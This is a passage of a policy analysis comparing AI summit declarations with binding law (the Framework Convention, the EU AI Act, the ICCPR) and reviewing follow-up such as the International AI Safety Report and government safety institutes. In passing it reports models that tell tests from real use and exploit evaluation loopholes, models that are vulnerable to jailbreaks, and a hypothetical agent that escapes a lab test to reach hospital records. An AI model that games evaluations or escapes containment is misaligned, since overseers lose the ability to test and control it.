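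The ministers who met the next day came closest to what Amnesty had wanted, although their group was larger and more varied and included Saudi Arabia, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* found that their statement lacked specificity but noted that it affirmed their commitment to international law, including UN resolutions and human rights. The ministers limited this commitment to "each state's obligations", so a state that had never ratified a particular treaty accepted no new obligations under it. Even so, governments have not acknowledged human rights law as plainly in any later declaration from the series.

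### The Paris statement and its critics

The February 2025 Paris statement calls for human rights to be central to AI and refers to both human rights law and humanitarian law. But it lists respect for these laws among the questions for "global reflection". This could mean reflecting on how old treaties apply to a new technology, which governments may well need to do. It could also mean reflecting on whether to respect the treaties at all, which a state settles when it ratifies them.

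*AI Summit* (2025), by the freedom of expression campaign group ARTICLE 19, calls this language "weak and generic". It also says the summit concentrated on private companies and paid too little attention to public bodies that use AI in welfare, migration and law enforcement. This second criticism seems more serious, because human rights law clearly applies when a government uses software to stop someone's benefits or to decide whom to search at a border.

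The digital rights group Access Now was kinder about the drafters' motives. In *AI Action Summit*, it credited the statement with "the right intentions" but found it "devoid of tangible action", and blamed geopolitics. It also regretted that the organisers invited only a few civil society groups to the official event.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, published its criticism while leaders were still travelling to Paris, so it was judging the agenda rather than the final statement. It complained that the main programme had no panel on discrimination or sustainability. It wanted human rights to be "a common baseline for AI deployment", especially where a system can seriously harm people, and thought the organisers had not explained how AI in the public interest would help fulfil human rights guarantees. The final statement did not explain this either.

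### What the General Assembly had already agreed

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution called *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*. It did so by consensus, meaning none of the 193 member states asked for a vote. The Seoul leaders welcomed the resolution two months later.

Access Now measured the Paris summit against this resolution and others from the same period. It said the Assembly had asserted that human rights and humanitarian law must apply to the entire life cycle of an AI system, including design, the collection of training data, testing, use and retirement. A company that trains recruitment software on biased records therefore has a human rights problem before any applicant uses the software.

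The Assembly also opposed the use of any system "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", and of any that puts people's rights at undue risk. This standard is much more demanding than a statement that rights are important. Suppose a police force wants to identify everyone at a demonstration by face recognition. If harm to rights is treated as only one risk to manage, the police can respond by promising better accuracy and stricter rules on storing the images. Under the Assembly's standard, they have to give up the system if no version of it could respect freedom of assembly.

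Access Now wrote that the UN General Assembly resolutions "prohibit" AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. This overstates their force, because the Assembly can only make recommendations on a subject like this. The resolutions can reasonably be compared with the summit declarations, since both are soft law. None of the declarations from the four summits repeats the advice to give up such systems. The states that endorsed the New Delhi text had accepted a stronger standard at the UN less than two years earlier.

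### Sovereignty, international law and "interests"

The New Delhi declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, does not contain the word "rights" or mention privacy, discrimination or dignity. The only laws it mentions are national ones. Its endorsers took note of a charter on access to AI that would operate "while respecting national laws", and wanted to build a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty".

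The Seoul leaders had used "democratic" to refer to political values, but the New Delhi text used it to refer to the distribution of technology, as in "Democratizing AI Resources" and a charter for the "Democratic Diffusion of AI". The New Delhi text describes people as citizens who will benefit and as individuals who need skills, but not as people with claims against their own government.

The Call for Control, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, states that AI "must be developed and used in line with international law". "Must" is a strong word for a declaration. International law includes human rights treaties, but it also covers subjects such as trade and the sea, so the sentence refers to human rights only by implication. It also does less to govern the development of AI than it appears to, because international law mainly binds states, and companies do most of the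 development.

The leaders may have left rights out because they had only a page and wanted to write about frontier models, but a short text that three civil society groups issued three days later covers both. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. It also names "systematic human rights violations" among the crises that governments must act to prevent.

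The Paris Call does not contain the phrases "human rights" or "international law". In the text from the Government of the Netherlands, policy makers recognise that legal frameworks should make clear who is responsible for "large-scale damages", both to protect "the interests of those affected" and to give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development".

A government can decide that one group's interests matter less than another's, but a right limits what the government may do even when most people would gain, and the person who holds it can object. Scale matters too, since a model that wrongly causes one family to lose its benefits has not caused large-scale damage. The signatories' promise to shield whistleblowers from "legal or professional retaliation" protects freedom of expression in practice, although they did not describe it that way.

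News reports of the Bridgetown Call to Action describe an appeal for investment and quote nothing from it about rights. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports the Finnish transport ministry's summary of the meeting, which was that countries should develop AI in a "human-centric" and well-governed way and share its benefits more evenly. The Bletchley endorsers had also used "human-centric", which has no settled legal meaning. allAfrica reported that Guterres warned in Bridgetown that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". His warning is closer to the subject of rights, since much of human rights law exists to limit what powerful institutions can do to people.

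### Does silence change anything?

A good legal reply to these criticisms is that the New Delhi declaration did not reduce people's legal protection. A declaration cannot amend a treaty, so Germany and Kenya had the same human rights obligations after endorsing it as before.

The reply is less convincing as a defence of the wording, because the endorsers are not all bound by the same treaties. China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy, expression and assembly, and the United States has done the same with the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Most of the leading AI companies are in those two countries.

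Both covenants date from 1966 and are also much older than the technology, so governments and courts have to work out what a right to privacy means for a model trained on billions of web pages. Soft law can help. When governments repeat that human rights apply throughout the life of an AI system, it is harder for any of them to argue later that some stage is exempt. The New Delhi endorsers did not repeat this. They mentioned only national laws, and a government that dislikes outside scrutiny could quote that wording to resist it.

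If human rights obligations apply whether or not a declaration mentions them, that still doesn't explain why they were left out. A government should lose nothing by mentioning them, and ministers in Seoul did so in a single clause.

### Why did the wording become thinner?

Ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration, which refers to democratic values and human rights. The New Delhi declaration lists 92 endorsers, including Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar. A host seeking so many endorsers has good reason to avoid subjects on which they disagree.

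But large groups have accepted human rights language before. China and Saudi Arabia both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to human rights three times, and the whole General Assembly accepted a stronger text in 2024. The Paris Call left the language out even though the Dutch government listed only nine states behind it, most of them democracies that had endorsed human rights wording elsewhere. The number of states involved can therefore help explain the wording of the New Delhi declaration, but not that of the Paris Call.

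The 10 February draft of the New Delhi text also did not mention human rights, so it is unlikely that anyone removed them at the last minute to attract more endorsers. Either some government had objected earlier, or the Indian drafters never included the words.

India's own priorities probably had more to do with it. The summit's seven themes were mainly about access, skills, science and growth, and the declaration follows them closely. But the host's priorities do not explain every case. France hosted both Paris meetings under the same president, yet human rights appeared in the 2025 statement and were missing from the Paris Call 21 months later.

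The positions of the United States and China may have affected the New Delhi declaration, which India wanted both countries to sign. The United States had accepted human rights wording at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden, then refused to sign the Paris statement under President Trump. Its public objections to the Paris summit's approach were about regulation, not rights, and there is no public evidence that either country asked India to leave human rights out of the New Delhi declaration. Neither country signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call, so their objections could have shaped those texts only if the drafters still hoped they would sign.

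For the texts of autumn 2026, the most likely explanation is that the drafters saw controlling frontier models as a separate subject from human rights. Because companies also signed the Paris Call, a sentence about states' treaty obligations would have been slightly awkward there. It would not have been a serious obstacle, since the UN Guiding Principles already describe companies' responsibility to respect human rights.

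Delegations showed their priorities more clearly at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, because each could submit its own statement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns, compares these statements. The Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did Türkiye, Japan or a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted human-centric AI "grounded in international human rights law".

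The three scholars conclude that the need for a global approach based on human rights "divides jurisdictions". Delegations did differ in what they chose to emphasise, but their statements are weaker evidence that any of them opposed such an approach. Japan and Türkiye had both endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which refers to human rights law. Uruguay, a member of the Group of 77, was willing to say more than the group did.

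The EU and Australia had endorsed the New Delhi declaration less than five months before they spoke up for human rights law in Geneva. Uruguay was not among the New Delhi endorsers. Most governments seem willing to accept human rights wording when another government proposes it, but even its supporters rarely refuse to endorse a text that lacks it. A host therefore has little reason to risk an argument by including it.

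### Access to AI as a human rights question

The scholars found one recurring subject in Geneva on which they thought the UN might secure real commitments: universal access to AI and the ability to govern the terms of that access. Focusing on access is not only a way of avoiding human rights.

The covenant on economic, social and cultural rights covers education, health, an adequate standard of living and the benefits of scientific progress. States that ratify it agree to work towards these rights over time, partly through international cooperation. In a district without a radiologist, software that reads chest scans could help a clinic find tuberculosis early, but not if the health ministry can't afford the computing power or the software works only in English. The New Delhi endorsers never used the word "rights", but they recognised the importance of making AI more affordable, which could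 help fulfil these rights.

Access can also help a government protect people from harm. According to 谭, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued in Bridgetown that safety and inclusion were inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

Xinhua reported that participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models. Regulators could use some of that capacity to check how a foreign model behaves in local conditions, although it is unclear from the reports how much would go to testing.

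But wider access does not guarantee that everyone benefits. The New Delhi declaration is mainly about access for countries, and a country's total computing power can grow while rural women or a linguistic minority get nothing from it. Human rights belong to individuals, and human rights law forbids discrimination, so a government must ask who has been left out. The declaration's motto, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", expresses the hope that everyone will benefit but gives no claim to people who are left out.

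The same computing power can serve a clinic or a surveillance programme. Before the 2025 Paris summit, EFF argued that countries must close the gap in access to AI without "replicating AI harms". It cited its work on Latin America, which applied inter-American human rights standards to public institutions' use of algorithms in decisions about people's rights. A declaration can cover both development and human rights. At Bletchley, governments put health, education, food security and the enjoyment of human rights in a single sentence. India could have done the same in New Delhi without changing any of its seven themes.

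## Which binding laws cover the same ground, and whom do they bind?

Existing laws and treaties cover most of what the summit declarations say about risk and rights. The Council of Europe has drawn up a treaty on AI and human rights, but it is not in force. The European Union has passed the AI Act, a regulation that binds companies directly, though it has postponed much of it. States that use AI also have duties under much older human rights treaties, above all the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which applies to companies only through national law.

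### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, and is separate from the EU. Its Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention in May 2024, and the first states signed it in Vilnius on 5 September that year. Eleven states from outside the organisation, including the United States, Japan and Mexico, took part in the negotiations, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The report lists the Bletchley Declaration among the political texts that inspired the negotiators, so the first summit contributed something to the treaty, though it is hard to tell how much.

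The treaty's aim, set out in Article 1, is that activities involving AI systems should be "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" throughout a system's life cycle (Council of Europe, 2024). States must protect dignity, equality and privacy, make AI use transparent, and ensure that someone is accountable for harm. They must also assess risks and provide remedies.

The drafters wanted states to apply their existing human rights obligations to AI, and did not intend to create new rights. They left states a lot of freedom over how to apply those obligations. Most articles require a state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can pass a new law or rely on an old one. Administrative guidance may be enough.

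Britain shows how much can depend on this freedom. It signed the Convention on the first day but has not ratified it. In a ministerial answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology*, the government said it would implement the Convention by "leveraging our existing human rights framework and sector-led regulation". But Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinates AI regulation. It asked for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The government's deadline to reply has passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

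If the committee is right, Britain could not meet the Convention's requirements just by keeping its present laws, because the drafters expected states to check that existing rules are "sufficient and effective". But the government would be the first to judge whether Britain's rules meet that standard.

### The choice about private companies

Under Article 3, states must apply the Convention in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. A firm that runs a city's benefits software under contract is covered in the same way as the city.

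For all other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the Convention's purpose. It can apply the Convention's main duties to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time. According to the explanatory report, voluntary measures may count, so a state can try to meet its binding duty through an industry code that no company has to join.

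The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, in a copy dated 23 October 2026, lists three declarations. Norway will apply the Convention's duties to private companies. The EU will do the same through the AI Act. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures but did not name them.

Suppose a company sells recruitment software in two countries. In one, it must follow legal rules on transparency and discrimination that implement the Convention. In the other, the government has only published guidance and asked firms to follow it. Both governments could argue that they comply with the Convention.

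Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that the unclear rule on companies makes the law less predictable and could jeopardise the treaty's overall aim. This is a serious weakness because private companies build most AI. Vladislava Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty's treatment of public and private actors has to be understood in the context of its negotiation. The negotiating states included several with very different views on regulating business, and some of them might not have signed if the rule had been stricter.

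### Security, defence and research

The Convention does not cover national defence at all. Its drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from all the organisation's work.

A state "shall not be required" to apply the Convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, but it may choose to. It must still respect international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, so it can also cover a company working for an intelligence agency. The Convention still applies to ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and to civilian uses of a system that also has security uses.

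Opinio Juris calls the Convention's national security exemption a "blanket exemption". That is fair in one respect, since the Convention does not require a government to show that each exempt use was necessary. The government will also usually be the first to decide what counts as national security, and some governments use the term broadly.

The defence exclusion is just as important in practice. CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance*, from a global alliance of civil society groups, accused Israel of hypocrisy for signing the Convention while using AI for mass surveillance and killings in Gaza. Even if the Convention were in force and Israel had ratified it, it would not cover matters of national defence.

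The Convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception could matter for incidents like those in the Call for Control. If an agent under test could break into a hospital's network and read patients' records, the developer could hardly claim that the test posed no risk to human rights.

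### Who would supervise it?

Governments would supervise one another through a Conference of the Parties, set up by Article 23. Its members would be representatives of the ratifying states and the EU. It would discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty and consider amendments. Its recommendations would not be binding, although the drafters expected states to take them into account in good faith. It has no fixed timetable for meetings, but it must meet if a majority of the parties ask.

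Article 24 requires each party to report, within two years of joining and periodically after that, on what it has done about public authorities and companies. The Conference would decide the format. If it asked governments only to list their policies, the reports might not show whether those policies work.

National bodies would provide the closest supervision. Article 26 requires every party to have at least one independent and impartial body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. It can be an existing data protection authority or equality body. It can also sit inside a government department if it has enough distance from the officials and politicians it oversees.

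Under Article 29, parties that disagree about what the Convention requires must negotiate or find another peaceful way to settle the dispute. The Convention has no court of its own and does not provide for fines. In most Council of Europe states, a person could still go to the European Court of Human Rights, but under the older European Convention on Human Rights.

### One ratification in two years

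The Convention is not in force. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories (20 states and the EU), according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit.

Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. The EU is not a member state, so it counts towards the five but not the three. At least four more ratifications are needed. If the last of these came in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027, and the first national reports might not arrive until the spring of 2029.

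None of the EU's 27 member states has signed in its own name. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) describes the AI Act as fully harmonising the EU's rules on AI, which probably explains why the EU joined on behalf of all of them. Treaties that the EU concludes bind its member states under EU law. But unless some EU countries also ratify separately, the three missing Council of Europe member states must be countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or Britain.

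China and India cannot sign the Convention for now, because they did not take part in the negotiations. Once it is in force, the Council of Europe can invite other states to join, but only if every existing party agrees. A summit host, by contrast, can seek endorsements from almost any government in a few days. A state that wants to leave the Convention must give formal notice, and its duties continue for at least three months afterwards.

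### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in all 27 member states, so companies must obey it even where no national law implements it. The Act is based on the Union's power to regulate its single market. It starts from the regulation of products, rather like the EU's rules for toys or lifts, whereas the Convention starts from the duties of states.

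Most duties under the EU AI Act fall on providers, the companies or public bodies that develop an AI system or model and put it on the market. The Act also binds importers, distributors and deployers, who use AI in their work. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that it applies to such businesses worldwide if they place AI on the EU market. A Californian company that sells a model in Germany therefore has to comply, but it has no duty under the Act towards people in Barbados if it sells them a separate product that nobody uses in the EU.

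#### Prohibited practices

Since 2 February 2025, the EU has banned some uses of AI whatever safeguards a company offers. Nobody may use AI to rate people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, or to infer the emotions of workers or pupils except for medical or safety reasons. Companies may not build face recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. Police may not use live face recognition in public places, except in cases such as a search for a missing person or a serious terrorist threat.

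CIVICUS Lens reports that human rights groups consider the safeguards on those police exceptions too weak. The groups also object that police and migration authorities can still use emotion recognition, even though existing systems show racial bias.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

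A provider breaks these rules if it sells a system intended to make such material, or if it sells a general image generator that predictably makes it and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against this. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse, including users' attempts to get round the safeguards. A user breaks them only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

The Seoul ministers did not say who would judge a developer's safeguards. In the EU, a regulator can fine a company whose safeguards it judges inadequate, and the company can challenge the decision in court.

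#### High-risk systems

The Act permits high-risk systems under strict conditions. Some are stand-alone systems used in sensitive areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Others are safety components in products that already need approval, such as medical devices.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must also be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The provider must then complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. For many stand-alone systems, the provider can do this check itself.

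The parts of the Act that the EU has postponed best match what human rights groups wanted from the summits, because they cover software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a police visit.

#### Frontier models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Since 2 August 2025, providers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

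Providers of the most powerful models have further duties because these models may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. They must evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or attack.

As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can add other models, and a provider can argue that its model should be excluded. A count of operations is easier to verify than a dangerous ability, but it is only a rough guide. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold.

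The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for prohibited practices is 7% or €35 million, and national authorities impose most of those fines. Endorsing a summit declaration gave no government any comparable power.

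The 2026 amendment also gave more work to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. The Office will supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model when companies in the same group develop both, as with a chatbot from the company that trained the model. It can inspect premises, accept binding promises from companies and impose periodic penalties. According to the amendment's preamble, the Commission should provide enough permanent expert staff for these tasks, subject to the EU's budget process.

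#### What the Act leaves out

The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

Research and testing before a system or model reaches the market are generally exempt as well, but tests in real-world conditions are not. It is unclear whether the exemption applies when an agent escapes from a laboratory test, since the developer did not plan a real-world test but the agent's actions had real-world effects. The Convention's exception, which covers any test that could interfere with rights, seems to fit this case better.

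### What the EU postponed, and until when

The Digital Omnibus was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the main high-risk rules were due to apply. The table gives the main dates. The date for sandboxes, where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision, comes from the law firm VdA.

| Duty | Earlier date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
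| Bans in the original Act | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| Commission enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
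| National sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In explaining the delay, the European Union pointed out that the technical standards companies would use to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities that would supervise them. Without them, a company might have had to guess what the law required. But the EU and its member states were responsible for much of this preparation, and the people who will wait longer for protection did not contribute to the delay.

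The new requirements will apply to some systems later than the table suggests. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company with a recruitment tool therefore has a reason to launch it by November 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

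The delay also affects the Framework Convention. When the EU ratified it in May 2026, it declared that it would apply the Convention's duties to companies through the AI Act. Less than two months later, it adopted the regulation that postponed the Act's high-risk rules, including the requirement that some users assess the impact on fundamental rights. The EU did not break the treaty, which is not yet in force, and other EU laws on data protection and discrimination still apply. But if the Convention enters into force in 2027, the EU, the only party to have ratified so far, may not yet be applying the main rules it said it would use to comply.

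### What the Covenant already requires

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has been in force since 1976 and has more than 170 parties, including the United States, Britain and India but not China.

Each party must respect the rights in the Covenant and ensure them for everyone in its territory and under its jurisdiction. The rights most relevant to AI include privacy, expression, assembly, a fair trial and equality before the law. A state cannot avoid these duties by handing a decision to software. A trial may be unfair if the court relies on a risk score that the defendant cannot challenge, whether a person or a model produced it.

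The Covenant is especially important for national security because it covers much of what the AI Act exempts and the Framework Convention lets states leave out. Suppose an intelligence agency uses a language model to read millions of private messages and pick out suspects. The state may choose not to apply the Framework Convention, and the AI Act does not apply if the system is used only for national security. But the agency is still interfering with privacy. The Council of Europe explains in its report on the Framework Convention that security measures that interfere with human rights need a basis in law and must respect the essence of the right. They must also be necessary and proportionate where the relevant treaty requires it. Reading millions of private messages to find a few suspects would be very hard to justify on that test.

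A state can suspend some Covenant rights, including privacy, in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. It has to declare the emergency officially and do no more than the situation strictly requires. It can never suspend certain other rights, such as the right to life and the right not to be tortured.

The Covenant applies to companies only through the state's duty to protect people from private abuse. If landlords use screening software that rejects applicants from an ethnic minority, those applicants have no claim against the software company under the Covenant. They need a national law against discrimination, and the state is at fault if it has not provided effective protection.

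This arrangement works less well when the company is abroad. A Kenyan family harmed by an American model is under Kenya's jurisdiction, but Kenya may have little power over the developer. The United States has that power but has long maintained that its Covenant duties do not extend beyond its own territory, so the state best placed to prevent the harm may deny any duty to the people who suffer it. Many human rights lawyers disagree with the US position, and the dispute is not specific to AI.

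The Human Rights Committee, a group of 18 independent experts, reviews reports from the parties and can criticise their laws. It can also hear complaints from individuals, but only against states that have accepted an additional protocol, which the United States, Britain, India and Japan have not. The Committee cannot fine anyone, and governments sometimes ignore its conclusions. National courts can enforce the Covenant more strongly, depending on how a country has brought it into its own law. When the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, it declared that the main articles would not be directly enforceable in its courts.

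### The declarations and the laws compared

The table uses the Convention's status on 23 October 2026.

| | Summit declarations | Framework Convention | EU AI Act | Covenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None; soft law | Treaty, not yet in force | Regulation in force since 2024; high-risk duties postponed | Treaty in force since 1976 |
| Who has legal duties | Nobody | States that ratify, and the EU, once it is in force | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | More than 170 states |
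| How it reaches companies | Requests and voluntary promises | Through measures that each state chooses | Directly | Through national law |
| National security | Varies by text, with no legal duties | States may leave it out; defence is excluded | Exempt if it is the system's only purpose, as are military and defence uses | Covered, with limits on what states may do |
| Supervising body | None with power over the endorsers | Conference of the Parties and independent national bodies | European Commission, through its AI Office, and national authorities | Human Rights Committee |
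| Sanction | Political criticism | No fines or court; states negotiate disputes | Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover; withdrawal from the market | Published findings, without fines |

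## What did governments carry out after each summit?

Governments kept some of their summit commitments even though no law required them to. After the Bletchley and Seoul summits, several governments set up institutes to test AI models, and Britain commissioned a regular scientific report on the risks. Both efforts continued through changes of government and shifts in political priorities. The next summit did not take up the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had discussed in Seoul, and some of the platforms in the New Delhi declaration are hard to find.

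### What would count as an implementation mechanism?

A complete implementation mechanism has five parts: a named body to do the work, a deadline, funding, a duty to report, and a review that compares the result with the promise. For example, if ministers agreed to share information about AI incidents, they would need to say which office collects the reports, when it starts, who pays its staff and when it publishes its totals. At their next meeting, they would have to review those totals and explain any gaps.

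No promise in the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris or New Delhi texts has all five parts, and most have none, so the critics are right about the wording. But a host government can supply the missing parts outside the declaration, for instance by giving the job to an agency that already has staff. Judging the promises fairly means checking what came of each one and whether governments would have acted anyway, since officials can use a summit to announce things they had already planned.

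### The International AI Safety Report

The clearest success is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces its mandate to the leaders who met at Bletchley Park. The Bletchley Declaration committed governments only to building a shared scientific understanding and supporting research. The British government commissioned the report, according to a press release from the International AI Safety Report (2026), and its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

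Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the project. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because the field changes too quickly for a yearly report to keep up, the writers also published two shorter updates. The first, on capabilities, is dated 15 October 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *First key update*, 2025). The second, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025).

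More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. An advisory panel with members nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN commented on a draft, but the writers had full discretion over the content. China, India, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine all nominated advisers, for example, but none of them could block a chapter on biological weapons. This probably explains why the report describes dangers in detail while the declarations grew vaguer.

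The report gained this clarity by narrowing its scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise with the most capable systems, and leaves the broader concerns to others, including a new UN scientific panel. The report therefore still follows up what the Bletchley endorsers wrote about frontier models, but now covers little of what they wrote about everyday harm.

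The United States is not among the 29 countries that nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The report does not recommend policies, so it is hard to show that any government changed course because of it. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his foreword to the 2026 edition to praise model evaluations and "dangerous capability thresholds" as practical ways to prevent severe failures, and called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature". That same month, India published a summit declaration that mentions neither risk nor thresholds.

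Still, there is a strong case that the summit caused this result. Scientists could have written a review without Bletchley, but it is hard to imagine so many governments nominating advisers to it. Measured against the five parts, the report has a responsible body, a sponsor and a regular publication schedule. Its future is not guaranteed, because no treaty or UN resolution requires anyone to produce the next edition.

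### The safety institutes

A group of governments and companies at Bletchley also agreed, separately from the Declaration, that states should help test new models before release. Publicly funded AI safety institutes would do much of this testing. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, credits a "Bletchley effect" for the institutes that Britain, the United States, Singapore and the EU set up.

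Governments' AI safety institutes were only partly a result of the Bletchley summit. Britain already had a Frontier AI Taskforce, and turned it into its institute around the time of the meeting. The United States announced an institute on the summit's first day, but President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days earlier and the plans were clearly well advanced. In the EU, the AI Office does this work under the AI Act. The summit gave these governments a deadline and gave others an example to copy. India was among the later ones. In February 2026, its government's Press Information Bureau listed an AI Safety Institute among the country's new institutions.

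In April 2024 the British and American institutes signed the first formal partnership of this kind, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). They planned to share test data and run joint red-team exercises, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

A month later, the British institute published its first results, on five unnamed language models. None could carry out longer, more complex tasks without a person overseeing it. All were "highly vulnerable" to basic jailbreaks, which are tricks to make a model ignore its safeguards, and some produced harmful answers even when nobody had tried to trick them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* reported these findings alongside doubts about the whole testing arrangement from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Testing was voluntary, so the institute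 running the tests depended on developers for access to their models.

Both governments then changed their institutes' names and priorities. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Singh and colleagues describe the new priorities as voluntary agreements with companies, work on international standards, and tests for national security risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons.

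They call this a broader scope than the earlier concern with bias and freedom of speech. For Britain it looks narrower, since the government told the institute not to focus on either subject. That removed a possible ally for people who hoped the institute would examine biased welfare software, but made very little difference to people worried about engineered pathogens.

Official interest in testing seems to have grown. In 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit its first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while the model's capabilities were assessed, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities, according to *AISN #77*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). No summit declaration calls on governments to seek such restrictions.

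The administration acted because it was worried about national security, not because of the summits. It refused to endorse the Paris statement and told the New Delhi summit that it rejected global governance of AI. The institutes in London and Washington have lasted largely because each government found a use for one at home. A government with no such use can close its institute without breaking any international rule.

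Testing AI models is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. An institute could therefore do exactly what governments wanted in 2023 and still miss a dangerous ability.

### The network of institutes

In Seoul, the ten countries and the EU that endorsed the leaders' declaration also signed a statement of intent on the science of AI safety. Computer Weekly reported that they wanted "complementarity and interoperability" between their institutes. This means that if Singapore and Britain test the same model, each should be able to use the other's results.

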